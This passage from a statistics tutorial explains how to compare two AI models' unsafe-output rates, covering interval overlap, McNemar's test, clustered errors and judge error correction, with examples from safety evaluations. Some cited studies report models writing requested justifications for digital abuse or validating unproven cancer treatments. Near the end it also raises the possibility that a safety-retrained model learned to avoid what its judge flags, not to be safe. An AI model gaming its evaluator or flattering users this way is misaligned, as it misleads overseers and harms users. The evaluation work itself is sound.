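How much two intervals overlap is more informative than whether they overlap. In *Inference by eye*, Cumming (2008) compares the overlap with the average length of the two overlapping arms, where an arm is the distance from an estimate to one end of its interval. The p-value is about 0.05 or less if the overlap is no more than about half that average, and about 0.01 or less if the intervals don't overlap.

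The intervals for A and B overlap by 1.6 points. A's lower arm is 3.7 points long and B's upper arm is 3.9, so the overlap is 0.43 of their average length, and the rule correctly indicates a significant difference. If A had produced 44 unsafe outputs, the overlap would be 0.75 of the average arm and the difference would not be significant, again as the rule indicates.

The figure of one half is rounded down. If both arms have length w and the intervals overlap by k arms, the estimates are (2 − k)w apart. The test requires a distance of at least √2 × w, so k can be as high as 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Rounding to 0.5 makes the rule slightly cautious, since an overlap of exactly half an arm gives p = 0.038. With 46 unsafe outputs from A, the overlap is 0.59 of an arm and the p-value is 0.0495, so applying the rule strictly would miss a significant result.

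Cumming checked the rule for two proportions with sample sizes from 2 to 100,000 and rates from 0% to 100%. He used Wilson intervals and took the p-values from Newcombe's interval for the difference. When the intervals overlapped by half an arm, the great majority of p-values were between 0.035 and 0.05, and almost all were between 0.025 and 0.05. When the intervals just touched, most were between 0.005 and 0.008.

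The rule requires that the samples be independent and that the longer of the two overlapping arms be no more than about twice the shorter. The second condition limits one sample to about four times the size of the other, or somewhat less if a rate is close to 0% or 100%. One of Cumming's examples, 7 events in 98 cases against 7 in 400, is right at the limit, with one arm twice as long as the other. The intervals barely overlap, and the p-value is 0.005. The rule often fails beyond this limit, but within it the rule works even for very small samples.

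Cumming describes a drawing method by John Sall that works for arms of any length. The analyst draws a circle around each estimate, with the arm as its radius. If the circles cross at a right angle, the two arms and the gap between the estimates again form a right-angled triangle, with the gap as its long side, and p is 0.05. If the circles overlap less, the difference is significant. The method assumes that each interval has two equal arms, so it is approximate for Wilson intervals.

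Readers also need to check what the bars on a chart represent, because some charts show one standard error on each side of the rate instead of a 95% interval, and the two look identical. Standard error bars that just touch correspond to p = 0.16, so a small gap between them is only weak evidence of a difference. Under Cumming's rule for these bars, a gap of at least one average standard error indicates a significant difference. A's bar would run from 13.9% to 18.1% and B's from 8.3% to 11.7%. The gap is 2.2 points and the average standard error is 1.9 points, so the difference is again significant under the rule.

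All of these rules are for charts that give no p-value. Cumming doesn't intend them to replace a calculation where one is possible.

### How to read two 95% intervals

If the intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. For Wald intervals, this follows from the two thresholds. It is also always true of Wilson intervals with Pearson's test, even when the models receive different numbers of prompts. However, it depends on correct standard errors. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of 30 questions, the usual formulas make both intervals too narrow, so they may fail to overlap even when the evidence for a difference is weak.

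If the intervals overlap but each estimate lies outside the other interval, the analyst cannot tell from the chart alone whether the difference is significant. A's intervals for 44 and 48 unsafe outputs both overlap B's in this way, but only the difference at 48 is significant. The analyst should compute an interval for the difference itself. For 48 against 30, Newcombe's method gives an interval of 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points, which excludes zero.

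If either model's interval contains the other model's estimate, the difference between independent samples is not significant at the 5% level. For Wald intervals, the gap between the estimates is then at most 1.96 times one model's standard error, which is smaller than the standard error of the difference. The rule also holds exactly for Wilson intervals and Pearson's test. If A's Wilson interval contains B's sample rate pB, the gap between pB and A's sample rate pA is at most 1.96√(pB(1 − pB)/nA). The squared standard error in Pearson's test is at least pA(1 − pA)/nB + pB(1 − pB)/nA. This sum is at least as large as its second term, so the gap is also at most 1.96 times Pearson's standard error.

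A non-significant difference does not show that two rates are equal. If A produces 40 unsafe outputs, its sample rate of 13.3% lies inside B's interval. But the Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, so A could still be considerably worse. Showing that two rates are nearly equal requires a narrow interval for the difference around zero, which usually takes many more prompts.

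*Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) has a passage almost identical to the one in *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme* (2023), but it makes the milder claim that partial overlap leaves some possibility of equal scores. Both papers still infer that two leading entries with similar intervals would likely score the same in the wider population. In the 2023 paper, those intervals are 0.686 to 0.744 and 0.674 to 0.731. If the two samples were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.05, and a difference of 0.05 might well decide a competition.

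Competition entries usually answer the same test questions, as two models do in a paired design. Calculating a separate interval for each model ignores how their outputs compare on each prompt, so Cumming rules out using interval overlap for paired data.

### Intervals of about 83%

Another solution is to change the confidence level so that the overlap check works. If the standard errors are equal, each interval must extend 1.96/√2, or 1.39, standard errors either side of its estimate, which makes it an 83.4% interval. Two such intervals touch when p is 0.05. At this level, A's Wilson interval is 13.3% to 19.1% and B's is 7.8% to 12.7%, so they don't overlap, which agrees with the test. When both models receive the same number of prompts, 83.4% Wilson intervals separate exactly when Pearson's test is significant.

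Simulations support the calculation. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, generated samples from skewed (log-normal) populations and counted how often the samples' confidence intervals did not overlap. In a typical set of 10,000 runs, the 95% intervals did not overlap in 0.5% of runs, close to the theoretical 0.6%, and the 84% intervals did not overlap in 4.6%, close to the intended 5%. They recommend 94% intervals to imitate a test at the 1% level and 76% intervals for the 10% level.

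Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, argues for plotting such intervals, an idea he traces to the statistician John Tukey. Readers will look for overlap anyway, so he would give them bars whose overlap means what they expect. He sees the main benefit in charts with many groups, where the reader wants to see a pattern, and there he also lengthens the bars to allow for the number of comparisons. He considers the intervals less important when there are only two groups.

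Cumming objects that readers will take the bars for 95% intervals. An 83.4% interval is about 29% narrower, so each rate would look more precise than it is. A reader who sees 13.3% to 19.1% for model A would underestimate how high or low its true rate could be. The right level also depends on the ratio of the standard errors, so one chart may need different levels for different pairs of models.

Some researchers report both 95% and 84% intervals, as the medical review *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure* does for its averages. Corotto suggests drawing his intervals as boxes with whiskers, which look different from ordinary error bars. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) develops intervals with built-in overlap tests for comparing machine learning algorithms. Some of these intervals are designed to stay valid when the analyst checks the results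 repeatedly as data arrive.

A chart of two models can show their 95% Wilson intervals and, beside them, the interval for the difference with a line at zero, so it doesn't need 83% intervals. In a chart of ten models, 83% intervals may be worth the risk of confusion if the label states their level prominently.

### Dividing opposite limits to get a ratio interval

The overlap check can also enter a calculation unnoticed. Suppose an analyst wants an interval for the risk ratio and already has a Wilson interval for each rate. It seems natural to divide A's lower limit by B's upper limit, and A's upper limit by B's lower one:

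lower limit = 12.3% / 13.9% = 0.88

upper limit = 20.6% / 7.1% = 2.90

Dividing one model's Wilson limits by the other's opposite limits gives an interval of 0.88 to 2.90 for the risk ratio. This includes 1, so it is consistent with equal rates, but the Katz interval, calculated on the log scale, is 1.04 to 2.45 and excludes 1. The divided interval can exclude 1 only if the two Wilson intervals don't overlap, so using it is equivalent to checking for overlap. Subtracting opposite limits similarly gives an interval for the difference of −1.6 to 13.5 points, which includes 0, while Newcombe's interval of 0.6 to 11.4 points excludes it.

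Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) specify this procedure in the supplement to their preprint, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*. They sent six conversational AI systems 1,600 prompts each, asking for first-person messages that justify digital abuse, such as tracking a partner's location. They define the lower limit of the risk ratio as the first rate's lower Wilson limit divided by the second rate's upper limit, and the upper limit as the first rate's upper limit divided by the second rate's lower limit. They call this the Newcombe method, but Newcombe's interval is for the difference between two rates, and it does not simply pair opposite limits.

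Their published counts show when this matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the requested justification for 29 of 400 prompts in which the victim had shown only implicit discomfort, and for 14 of 400 in which she had explicitly refused. The ratio is 2.07. Dividing the Wilson limits gives an interval of 0.88 to 4.87, while the log method gives 1.11 to 3.86. Pearson's test gives p = 0.019, so the log interval agrees with the test and the divided one doesn't. (All three calculations treat the prompts as independent, although the team wrote five versions of each scenario.)

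Lyu and colleagues report risk ratios without intervals, so the formula did not affect any interval in the preprint. It would have made little difference to their largest contrasts. For example, Claude wrote 30 justifications for 320 prompts about a spouse or live-in partner and 1 for 320 prompts about a stranger, a risk ratio of 30. Dividing the Wilson limits gives an interval of 3.8 to 237 for that ratio, and the log method gives 4.1 to 219. The formula is a problem for moderate differences, where it can hide a significant result.

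An analyst can still build a valid ratio interval from Wilson limits by correctly combining their distances from the estimates. For the lower limit, the distances on the log scale are ln(16/12.29), or 0.264, for A and ln(13.92/10), or 0.331, for B. Dividing A's lower limit by B's upper limit adds these distances, which gives 0.595. The correct method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.423. Subtracting 0.423 from the log of the ratio, 0.470, and exponentiating gives a lower limit of 1.05. The same steps give an upper limit of 2.45, and both limits match Koopman's to two decimal places.

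## Shared prompts, repeated samples and related prompts

The chi-square test, the Newcombe interval and the overlap rules all treat the 600 outputs of models A and B as independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by giving both models the same prompts, sampling each prompt several times, or including several wordings of one request. Shared prompts usually make a real difference easier to detect if the analysis accounts for the pairing. Repeated samples and rewordings make a study look larger than it is.

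### Why the ordinary chi-square test is wrong for shared prompts

Suppose A and B answered the same 300 prompts and again gave 48 and 30 unsafe outputs. The ordinary test compares the gap of 6 points with a standard error that combines the errors of two separate samples. With shared prompts, those errors are linked. If the draw happens to include many provocative prompts, both sample rates will be too high, and much of the error disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other. Miller, who proposed paired and clustered standard errors for language model evaluations in 2024, gives the standard error of the difference as

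√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their labels across prompts. If r is zero, this is the formula for separate samples. If r is 0.58, the standard error for A and B falls from 2.7 points to 1.8.

The ordinary chi-square test would still use 2.7 points. For two models with equal true rates and this correlation, it would give a false alarm in only about 0.2% of studies instead of 5%, and it would miss many real differences. A negative correlation would cause the opposite error, but the same prompts tend to be hard for different models. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The benchmarks listed there test knowledge and reading, so safety labels may behave differently.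 When unsafe outputs are rare, the correlation also has a maximum, which is 0.76 for rates of 16% and 10%.

The gain in precision can be large. When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, but his formula gives one half.)

### McNemar's test on discordant pairs

A paired design needs a different 2×2 table that crosses A's label with B's label on each prompt. Its four cells count the prompts that elicited unsafe outputs from both models, from A only, from B only, and from neither. If A gave unsafe outputs on 48 prompts and B on 30, both might have been unsafe on 24 prompts, leaving 24 where only A was unsafe and 6 where only B was. The same totals could also come from 5 prompts where both were unsafe, 43 where only A was, and 25 where only B was.

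The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for such tables in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which exactly one model gives an unsafe output. If the models have the same true rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to go against either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. With b prompts unsafe only for A and c unsafe only for B, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

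and the analyst compares it with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 24 and 6, this is 18²/30, or 10.8, and p is about 0.001. For 43 and 25, it is 18²/68, or 4.76, and p is 0.029.

| Unsafe for both | Only A | Only B | χ² | p-value (χ²) | p-value (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 30 | 4.15 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 43 | 25 | 4.76 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 33 | 15 | 6.75 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
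| 24 | 24 | 6 | 10.8 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 30 | 18 | 0 | 18.0 | 0.00002 | 0.000008 |

Every row has the same totals, so it has the same two Wilson intervals. A chart of those intervals would look the same whether the p-value was 0.04 or 0.00002.

The result for 43 and 25 almost matches the ordinary χ² of 4.77 because the two models' labels are nearly unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, both models would be unsafe on about 300 × 0.16 × 0.10 = 4.8 prompts, and here both are unsafe on 5. The pairing therefore adds almost no information.

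A reader who has only the two models' totals from a shared prompt set can't calculate McNemar's test statistic, but can find its lowest possible value by assuming that no prompt drew unsafe outputs from both models. In the comparison by Arrieta and colleagues, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe outputs and DeepSeek-R1 gave 151 on the same 1,260 prompts. With no overlap, χ² would be 136²/166, or about 111, so the difference is significant however many prompts drew unsafe outputs from both. This calculation doesn't account for similarity among the prompts.

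The test doesn't use the 270 prompts on which A and B agree, because they contain no evidence about which model is worse. They do affect the size of the difference between the two rates. Discordant counts of 24 and 6 would give the same p-value on three million prompts as on 300, but with three million the rates would differ by only 6 unsafe outputs per million.

### Exact and mid-p versions

The chi-square form is an approximation, and the exact form uses the coin toss directly. With 30 discordant pairs, the analyst calculates the probability of 6 or fewer heads in 30 fair tosses and doubles it, which gives 0.0014. Like Fisher's test, the exact form is conservative because it can produce only a limited set of p-values. With 5 discordant pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

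The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It gives 0.0009 for 24 against 6 and 0.029 for 43 against 25. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the false-alarm rates and power of these versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and concluded that the mid-p and chi-square versions are both better than the exact one. A common rule is to avoid the chi-square version when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a paper comparing systems that label medical literature, follows this rule and uses the mid-p version instead.

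*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact test to compare two versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained one version, Instruct, to answer directly and the other, Think, to write out its reasoning first. Both answered the same 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The final answer was unsafe on 7.6% of prompts for Think and 3.9% for Instruct, a difference of 3.7 percentage points (exact p = 0.0090).

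The published figures imply that 25 prompts drew unsafe outputs only from Think, 9 only from Instruct and 8 from both. For these counts, the chi-square form of McNemar's test gives p = 0.006, while the ordinary chi-square test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.020. Both are below 0.05, but Latif and colleagues ran six such comparisons and calculated a stricter threshold of 0.0083 to allow for this. The p-value from the exact form of McNemar's test, 0.0090, is just above that threshold. The researchers also warn that the two versions had different training data and objectives, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

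In another of the six comparisons, the result is significant with the chi-square version of the test but not with the exact version. Latif and colleagues compared the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 1,626 prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. The unsafe-output rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with reasoning on, and the exact p-value was 0.0535. These figures imply discordant counts of 112 and 84, for which the chi-square p-value is 0.046. As with the tests for separate samples, the analyst should choose the version before seeing the results.

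In statsmodels, `mcnemar([[24, 24], [6, 246]])` performs the exact test. The rows are A's labels and the columns are B's, with unsafe first. Setting `exact=False` gives the chi-square form with a continuity correction, which lowers χ² from 10.8 to 9.6 here. Adding `correction=False` removes the correction. Passing the ordinary table of models and labels, `[[48, 252], [30, 270]]`, raises no error, but the result is meaningless because the function treats 252 and 30 as the discordant pairs.

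### Intervals for a paired difference

The difference is still 6 points, but its interval now depends on the discordant pairs. The standard error for the paired Wald interval is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For 24 and 6, the standard error is √(30 − 1.08)/300, or 1.79 points, the same value that Miller's formula gives with r = 0.58, and the interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points. For 43 and 25, the standard error is 2.73 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 11.3 points. To match the precision of the 24-and-6 case with separate prompt sets, an analyst would need about 700 prompts per model instead of 300 shared ones.

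The paired Wald interval fails when discordant pairs are scarce. If the two models agree on every prompt, it runs from 0 to 0, however few prompts they answered. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, adapted his method for separate samples to solve this problem. The paired version uses the same distances from each sample rate to its Wilson limits, with a correction for the correlation r. In percentage points, the limits for the 24-and-6 case are

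6 − √(3.71² − 2r × 3.71 × 3.92 + 3.92²) = 2.5

6 + √(4.57² − 2r × 4.57 × 2.91 + 2.91²) = 9.7

The analyst calculates r from the paired table, by subtracting the product of the two discordant counts from the product of the two concordant ones. Dividing the result by the square root of the product of all four row and column totals gives

r = (24 × 246 − 24 × 6) / √(48 × 252 × 30 × 270) = 0.58

For 43 and 25, r is 0.006, and the interval is 0.6 to 11.4 points, the same as for separate samples.

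Newcombe tested ten methods on 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with between 10 and 100 pairs. The 95% Wald interval contained the true difference 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. The Wilson-based interval averaged 95% coverage but fell to 64% for some combinations. This interval can shrink to a single point if the models agree on every prompt and are unsafe on exactly half of them, because the estimated correlation is then 1.

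His preferred simple version slightly reduces a positive r by subtracting half the number of prompts from the numerator, and sets r to zero if the result is negative. This raises average coverage to 97% and minimum coverage to 90%. For the 24-and-6 case, it gives an interval of 2.4 to 9.8 percentage points. With 300 prompts and 30 discordant pairs, all of these intervals lead to the same conclusion. The correction matters more for a single safety category with 20 or 30 prompts.

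### Sampling each prompt several times

An analyst can also send each of 300 prompts to each model ten times, which gives 3,000 outputs per model. If 480 of A's outputs and 300 of B's are unsafe, the ordinary chi-square test gives a p-value of about 5 in a trillion, the same as if every output came from a different prompt. But outputs from the same prompt often have the same result, so these 3,000 outputs contain much less information than outputs from 3,000 different prompts would.

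To see how much less, let x be the unsafe-output rate on one particular prompt, over endless repetitions. Some of the uncertainty in a model's overall rate comes from which prompts the analyst happened to draw, since x differs between them. The rest comes from the randomness of the outputs to each prompt. With n prompts and K outputs per prompt, the variance of the sample rate is

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

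where Var(x) is the variance between prompts and E[x(1 − x)] is the average variance within a prompt. Both Miller and Latif and colleagues use this decomposition. More repetitions shrink only the second term. Only more prompts shrink the first.

Model A's overall rate of 16% could arise because it is unsafe 80% of the time on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others or, at the other extreme, because it is unsafe 16% of the time on every prompt.

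| Standard error of A's rate, in points | Risk concentrated in a fifth of prompts | Same risk on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one output each | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 300 prompts, ten outputs each | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Treating 3,000 outputs as independent | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the risk is concentrated in some prompts, ten times as many outputs barely improve the estimate. The 3,000 outputs give about as much precision as 380 prompts with one output each, so an analyst who treats them as independent reports a standard error that is almost three times too small. When the risk is the same on every prompt, sampling a prompt again improves the estimate as much as writing a new one. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, but a harmless question and a skilled attack are unlikely to carry the same risk.

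The intra-cluster correlation (ρ) measures how concentrated a model's unsafe outputs are on particular prompts. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, where a cluster is all outputs to one prompt. It is 0.76 in the concentrated case and 0 in the uniform one. If both A and B had a ρ of 0.76 and each answered its own 300 prompts ten times, the correct p-value for 480 against 300 unsafe outputs would be about 0.014.

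The best number of outputs per prompt depends on ρ. In Miller's example, prompts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in difficulty. Two outputs per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of outputs can reduce it by more than two thirds. In the concentrated case, two outputs per prompt reduce the variance by only 12%. In a July 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed recommends three or five outputs per input, with a pilot run first if cost is a concern. Its estimates of ρ from comparisons on a set of exam questions ranged from about 0 to 0.9.

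To compare two models on shared prompts, the analyst averages each model's labels for each prompt, subtracts one average from the other, and calculates the standard error from the 300 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies because it requires exactly one label from each model for each prompt.

Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the model under study. In the simplest case, where safety depends on a single choice of word, a model that is unsafe 16% of the time on every prompt would have a measured unsafe rate of 0% at temperature zero.

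Temperature zero doesn't reliably remove the randomness either. Latif and colleagues ran 200 prompts twice at this setting, with the same recorded settings each time, on a small reasoning model and a version retrained for safety. The retrained version's unsafe-output rate was 3 points higher than the original's in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. With eight outputs per prompt at a higher temperature, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.6.

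Combining repeated outputs by majority vote also changes the quantity being measured. If a prompt elicits unsafe outputs 30% of the time, the majority of three outputs is unsafe only 22% of the time. At least one of ten outputs is unsafe 97% of the time. That may be the right measure when an attacker can keep trying, but it isn't the unsafe-output rate.

### Rewordings and the design effect

Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated outputs. Suppose the 300 prompts for each model are really 60 requests, each in five wordings, so that each request forms a cluster. If every cluster has k members, the variance of the rate is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

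1 + (k − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. With five wordings and a ρ of 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The 300 prompts are then worth 300/2.2, or about 136 independent ones.

If A and B each received their own set of 60 requests, dividing χ² by the design effect of 2.2 gives an approximate correction. The statistic falls from 4.77 to 2.17, and the p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.14. The standard error of the difference grows by a factor of √2.2, from 2.7 to 4.1 points, so the Wald interval for the difference becomes −2.0 to 14.0 points.

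| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | p-value for 48 against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 136 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 60 | 0.33 |

Any ρ above about 0.06 makes the difference non-significant, and a value of 0.3 is plausible for rewordings. Miller reports standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error that accounts for this grouping was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures come from correct-or-incorrect labels on capability tests, so an analyst with safety data should estimate ρ from that data.

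### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

The design effect is convenient for planning, but it assumes clusters of equal size and needs a value for ρ. Clustered standard errors avoid both by working directly from the data. For a paired comparison, the analyst scores each prompt 1 if only A was unsafe, −1 if only B was, and 0 otherwise. Let d be a prompt's score and d̄ the average score, which is the difference between the two rates. The standard error is

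(1/n) × √(Σ (sum of d − d̄ within each request)²)

where Σ adds up the squared sums for all the requests. The ordinary standard error squares each prompt's deviation separately. Here the analyst adds the deviations within a request first, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other and those in opposite directions cancel. If A alone is unsafe on all five wordings of a request and d̄ is 0.06, each deviation is 0.94. Their sum is 4.7, and its square is 22.1. Squaring the five deviations separately and adding the results gives only 4.4.

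In a paired comparison, rewordings affect the standard error through the correlation between the scores d, not between one model's labels. If all five wordings of a request produce unsafe outputs from both models, every score is 0 and the request adds little to the standard error. Sharing prompts can therefore cancel some of the effect of rewordings, so a single model's design effect may overcorrect when applied to a paired difference.

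Anthropic recommends clustering standard errors on the unit of randomization, which is whatever the evaluator drew independently. If an evaluator drew 60 requests, wrote five wordings of each and sampled every wording ten times, the cluster is the request. Clustering by wording would still leave the standard error too small.

Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, so they need a large number of clusters. With fewer than about 40, the standard errors tend to be too small. Bowyer and colleagues' later criticism of using Miller's methods on small datasets therefore applies to a study with 300 prompts if they come from only 15 requests.

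Another approach is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters. For the 60 requests, the steps are

1. Draw 60 requests at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each draw, keep every wording, every repeated output and both models' labels.
3. Calculate the difference between the two rates.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

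Keeping both models' labels together preserves the pairing. Keeping all the wordings and repeated outputs together preserves the similarity within each request.

Indeed compared this method with alternatives in a simulation with 200 inputs, five outputs per input and a true accuracy of 70%. The cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of 2,000 trials and were 5.9 points wide on average. A version that also resampled the outputs within each input had 98.9% coverage and intervals 7.8 points wide, because it counted the randomness within inputs twice. Intervals based on majority votes never contained the true accuracy, since the vote measures a different quantity. A clustered normal approximation did as well as the cluster bootstrap, with 94.7% coverage. However, the simulation had a ρ of only about 0.025 and at least 100 inputs in every setting, so it doesn't show how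 the methods perform when there are only a few groups and the outputs within each group are strongly related.

Latif and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap to test a method for restoring safety to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. They sampled 200 prompts eight times each. The original model gave 247 unsafe outputs on 1,600 (15.4%) and the retrained one gave 159 (9.9%), close to the rates of A and B. Resampling whole prompts, with both models' outputs kept together, gave an interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points for the reduction. Treating all the outputs as independent gives a similar interval, 3.2 to 7.8. Ignoring the repeated sampling makes the interval too narrow and ignoring the pairing makes it too wide. These two errors nearly cancel here, but they may not in other data.

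### Regression with clustering

A regression can handle shared prompts, repeated outputs and rewordings together, and can adjust for differences such as topic or language. The data should have one row per output, with columns for the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), the model and the request. In statsmodels, `ols('unsafe ~ model', data).fit(cov_type='cluster', cov_kwds={'groups': data['request']})` estimates the difference between the two rates with a clustered standard error. If every request has one wording and one output per model, this standard error is almost identical to the paired one, which is 1.8 points in the 24-and-6 case. Replacing `ols` with `logit` gives the log odds ratio instead.

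*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much clustering can widen an interval. The study compared two ways a user might frame a question, rather than two models, and tested them across 14 models from six companies. In one framing, the user agreed with the medical evidence, for example by supporting chemotherapy or doubting colloidal silver. In the other, the user promoted an unproven treatment or doubted a proven one. The team covered 30 treatments and sent the same five questions either as one conversation or as separate prompts. A judge labelled each set of five responses as a whole.

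The responses were unsafe in 93 of 644 conversations (14.4%) when the user's view went against the evidence, and in 32 of 628 (5.1%) when it agreed. Treating the conversations as independent gives an odds ratio of 3.14, with an interval of 2.07 to 4.78. The team then used generalized estimating equations, a regression method for clustered data, with each model as a cluster and an adjustment for whether the questions came in one conversation or separately. The odds ratio barely changed, to 3.04, but its interval widened to 1.32 to 7.01. The new interval is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, as if the study had a quarter as many conversations.

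The likely reason is that the framing affected some models much more than others. Every model received both framings, so a model that is unsafe overall raises both rates, which largely cancels when the rates are compared, but differences in how strongly models respond to the framing do not cancel. The models' unsafe rates ranged from 0.8% to 36.8%. The narrower interval describes the effect of framing on these 14 models, and the wider one is better suited to predicting the effect on other models.

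Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because 14 clusters are few for this method. The conversations were also related by treatment, which the regression did not account for. Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled each prompt only once, so they could not estimate how much a model's responses vary from run to run.

They also analysed their data in pairs, matching conversations with the same model, treatment and format. In 124 of the 569 pairs, the safety grade was lower under the framing that went against the evidence, and in 70 it was higher. Their sign test on these counts uses the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's exact test and gives p < 0.001. However, the test treats the pairs as independent, even though they come from only 14 models.

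An analyst comparing two models can't cluster by model, because there would be only two clusters. Clustering by request lets the result generalize to new requests of the same kind, but only for those two models.

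## Judge errors, refusals and missing outputs

Every interval and test so far, including the clustered ones, assumes that the judge's labels are correct and that each prompt produced an output to label. Judge errors, refusals and missing outputs can each change the measured gap between two models, and collecting more prompts does not fix any of these problems.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the observed rate

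Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge labels unsafe. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly safe outputs that it labels safe, so its false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. The true labels come from a more trusted standard, usually careful human reviewers who apply the same policy.

If p is the true rate, the judge correctly flags p × Se of all outputs and wrongly flags (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The observed rate q is the sum:

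q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a model that is never unsafe would still have an observed rate of 5%. False positives therefore swamp the real differences when unsafe outputs are rare:

| True rates | Observed rates | True ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 39% and 22% | 2.0 | 1.77 |
| 10% and 5% | 13.5% and 9.3% | 2.0 | 1.46 |
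| 2% and 1% | 6.7% and 5.9% | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 5.2% and 5.1% | 2.0 | 1.02 |

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, model A's corrected unsafe-output rate is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11/0.85, or 12.9%. Model B's is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. The correction increases the difference from 6 to 7.1 percentage points and the risk ratio from 1.6 to 2.2. Under these error rates, about 14 of B's 30 unsafe labels would be false positives, compared with 13 of A's 48.

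The corrected rate is negative if the observed rate is below 1 − Sp. This usually means that the estimate of specificity is slightly wrong or that the sample happened to contain few false positives. The formula fails if Se + Sp equals 1, because the judge then flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate.

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the chi-square test remains valid without correction, because equal true rates produce equal observed rates. The errors only reduce the test's power to detect a real difference. The loss can be large in a paired design, because a false positive on one of two safe outputs creates a discordant pair. In the earlier example with discordant counts of 24 and 6, McNemar's test gave p = 0.001. If those labels were the true ones and the judge above made independent errors on the two outputs, the expected discordant counts would be about 34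 and 19, giving χ² = 4.4 and p = 0.04.

### When the judge errs more often on one model

Unequal errors are worse, because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose both models have a true rate of 10% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its false-positive rate is 5% on one model and 2% on the other. The observed rates are then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

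With 300 prompts per model, the chi-square test would find a significant difference in about 17% of studies instead of 5%. With 3,000 prompts per model, it would find one in about 89%, because the judge's bias appears as a difference between the models and a larger sample measures that difference more precisely.

Such a gap could easily arise if one model writes long warnings that quote the dangerous request and the judge mistakes some of them for compliance. Training can also cause it. When Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B for safety, Claude Opus 4.8 provided the scores that guided the training and also judged the main test. The retrained model may therefore have learned to avoid what this judge flags rather than what is unsafe.

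The judge flagged 247 of the original model's outputs and 159 of the retrained model's. If the true unsafe rates were equal and the judge made no false positives, its sensitivity on the retrained model would have to be 64% (159/247) of its sensitivity on the original. A difference that large seems unlikely, but only independent labels could rule it out. Latif and colleagues list independent and human judging as future work.

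### Uncertainty in the corrected rates

An analyst only ever has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their sampling error belongs in the interval. If the analyst estimated them from m₁ truly unsafe and m₀ truly safe outputs, the approximate standard error of a corrected rate is

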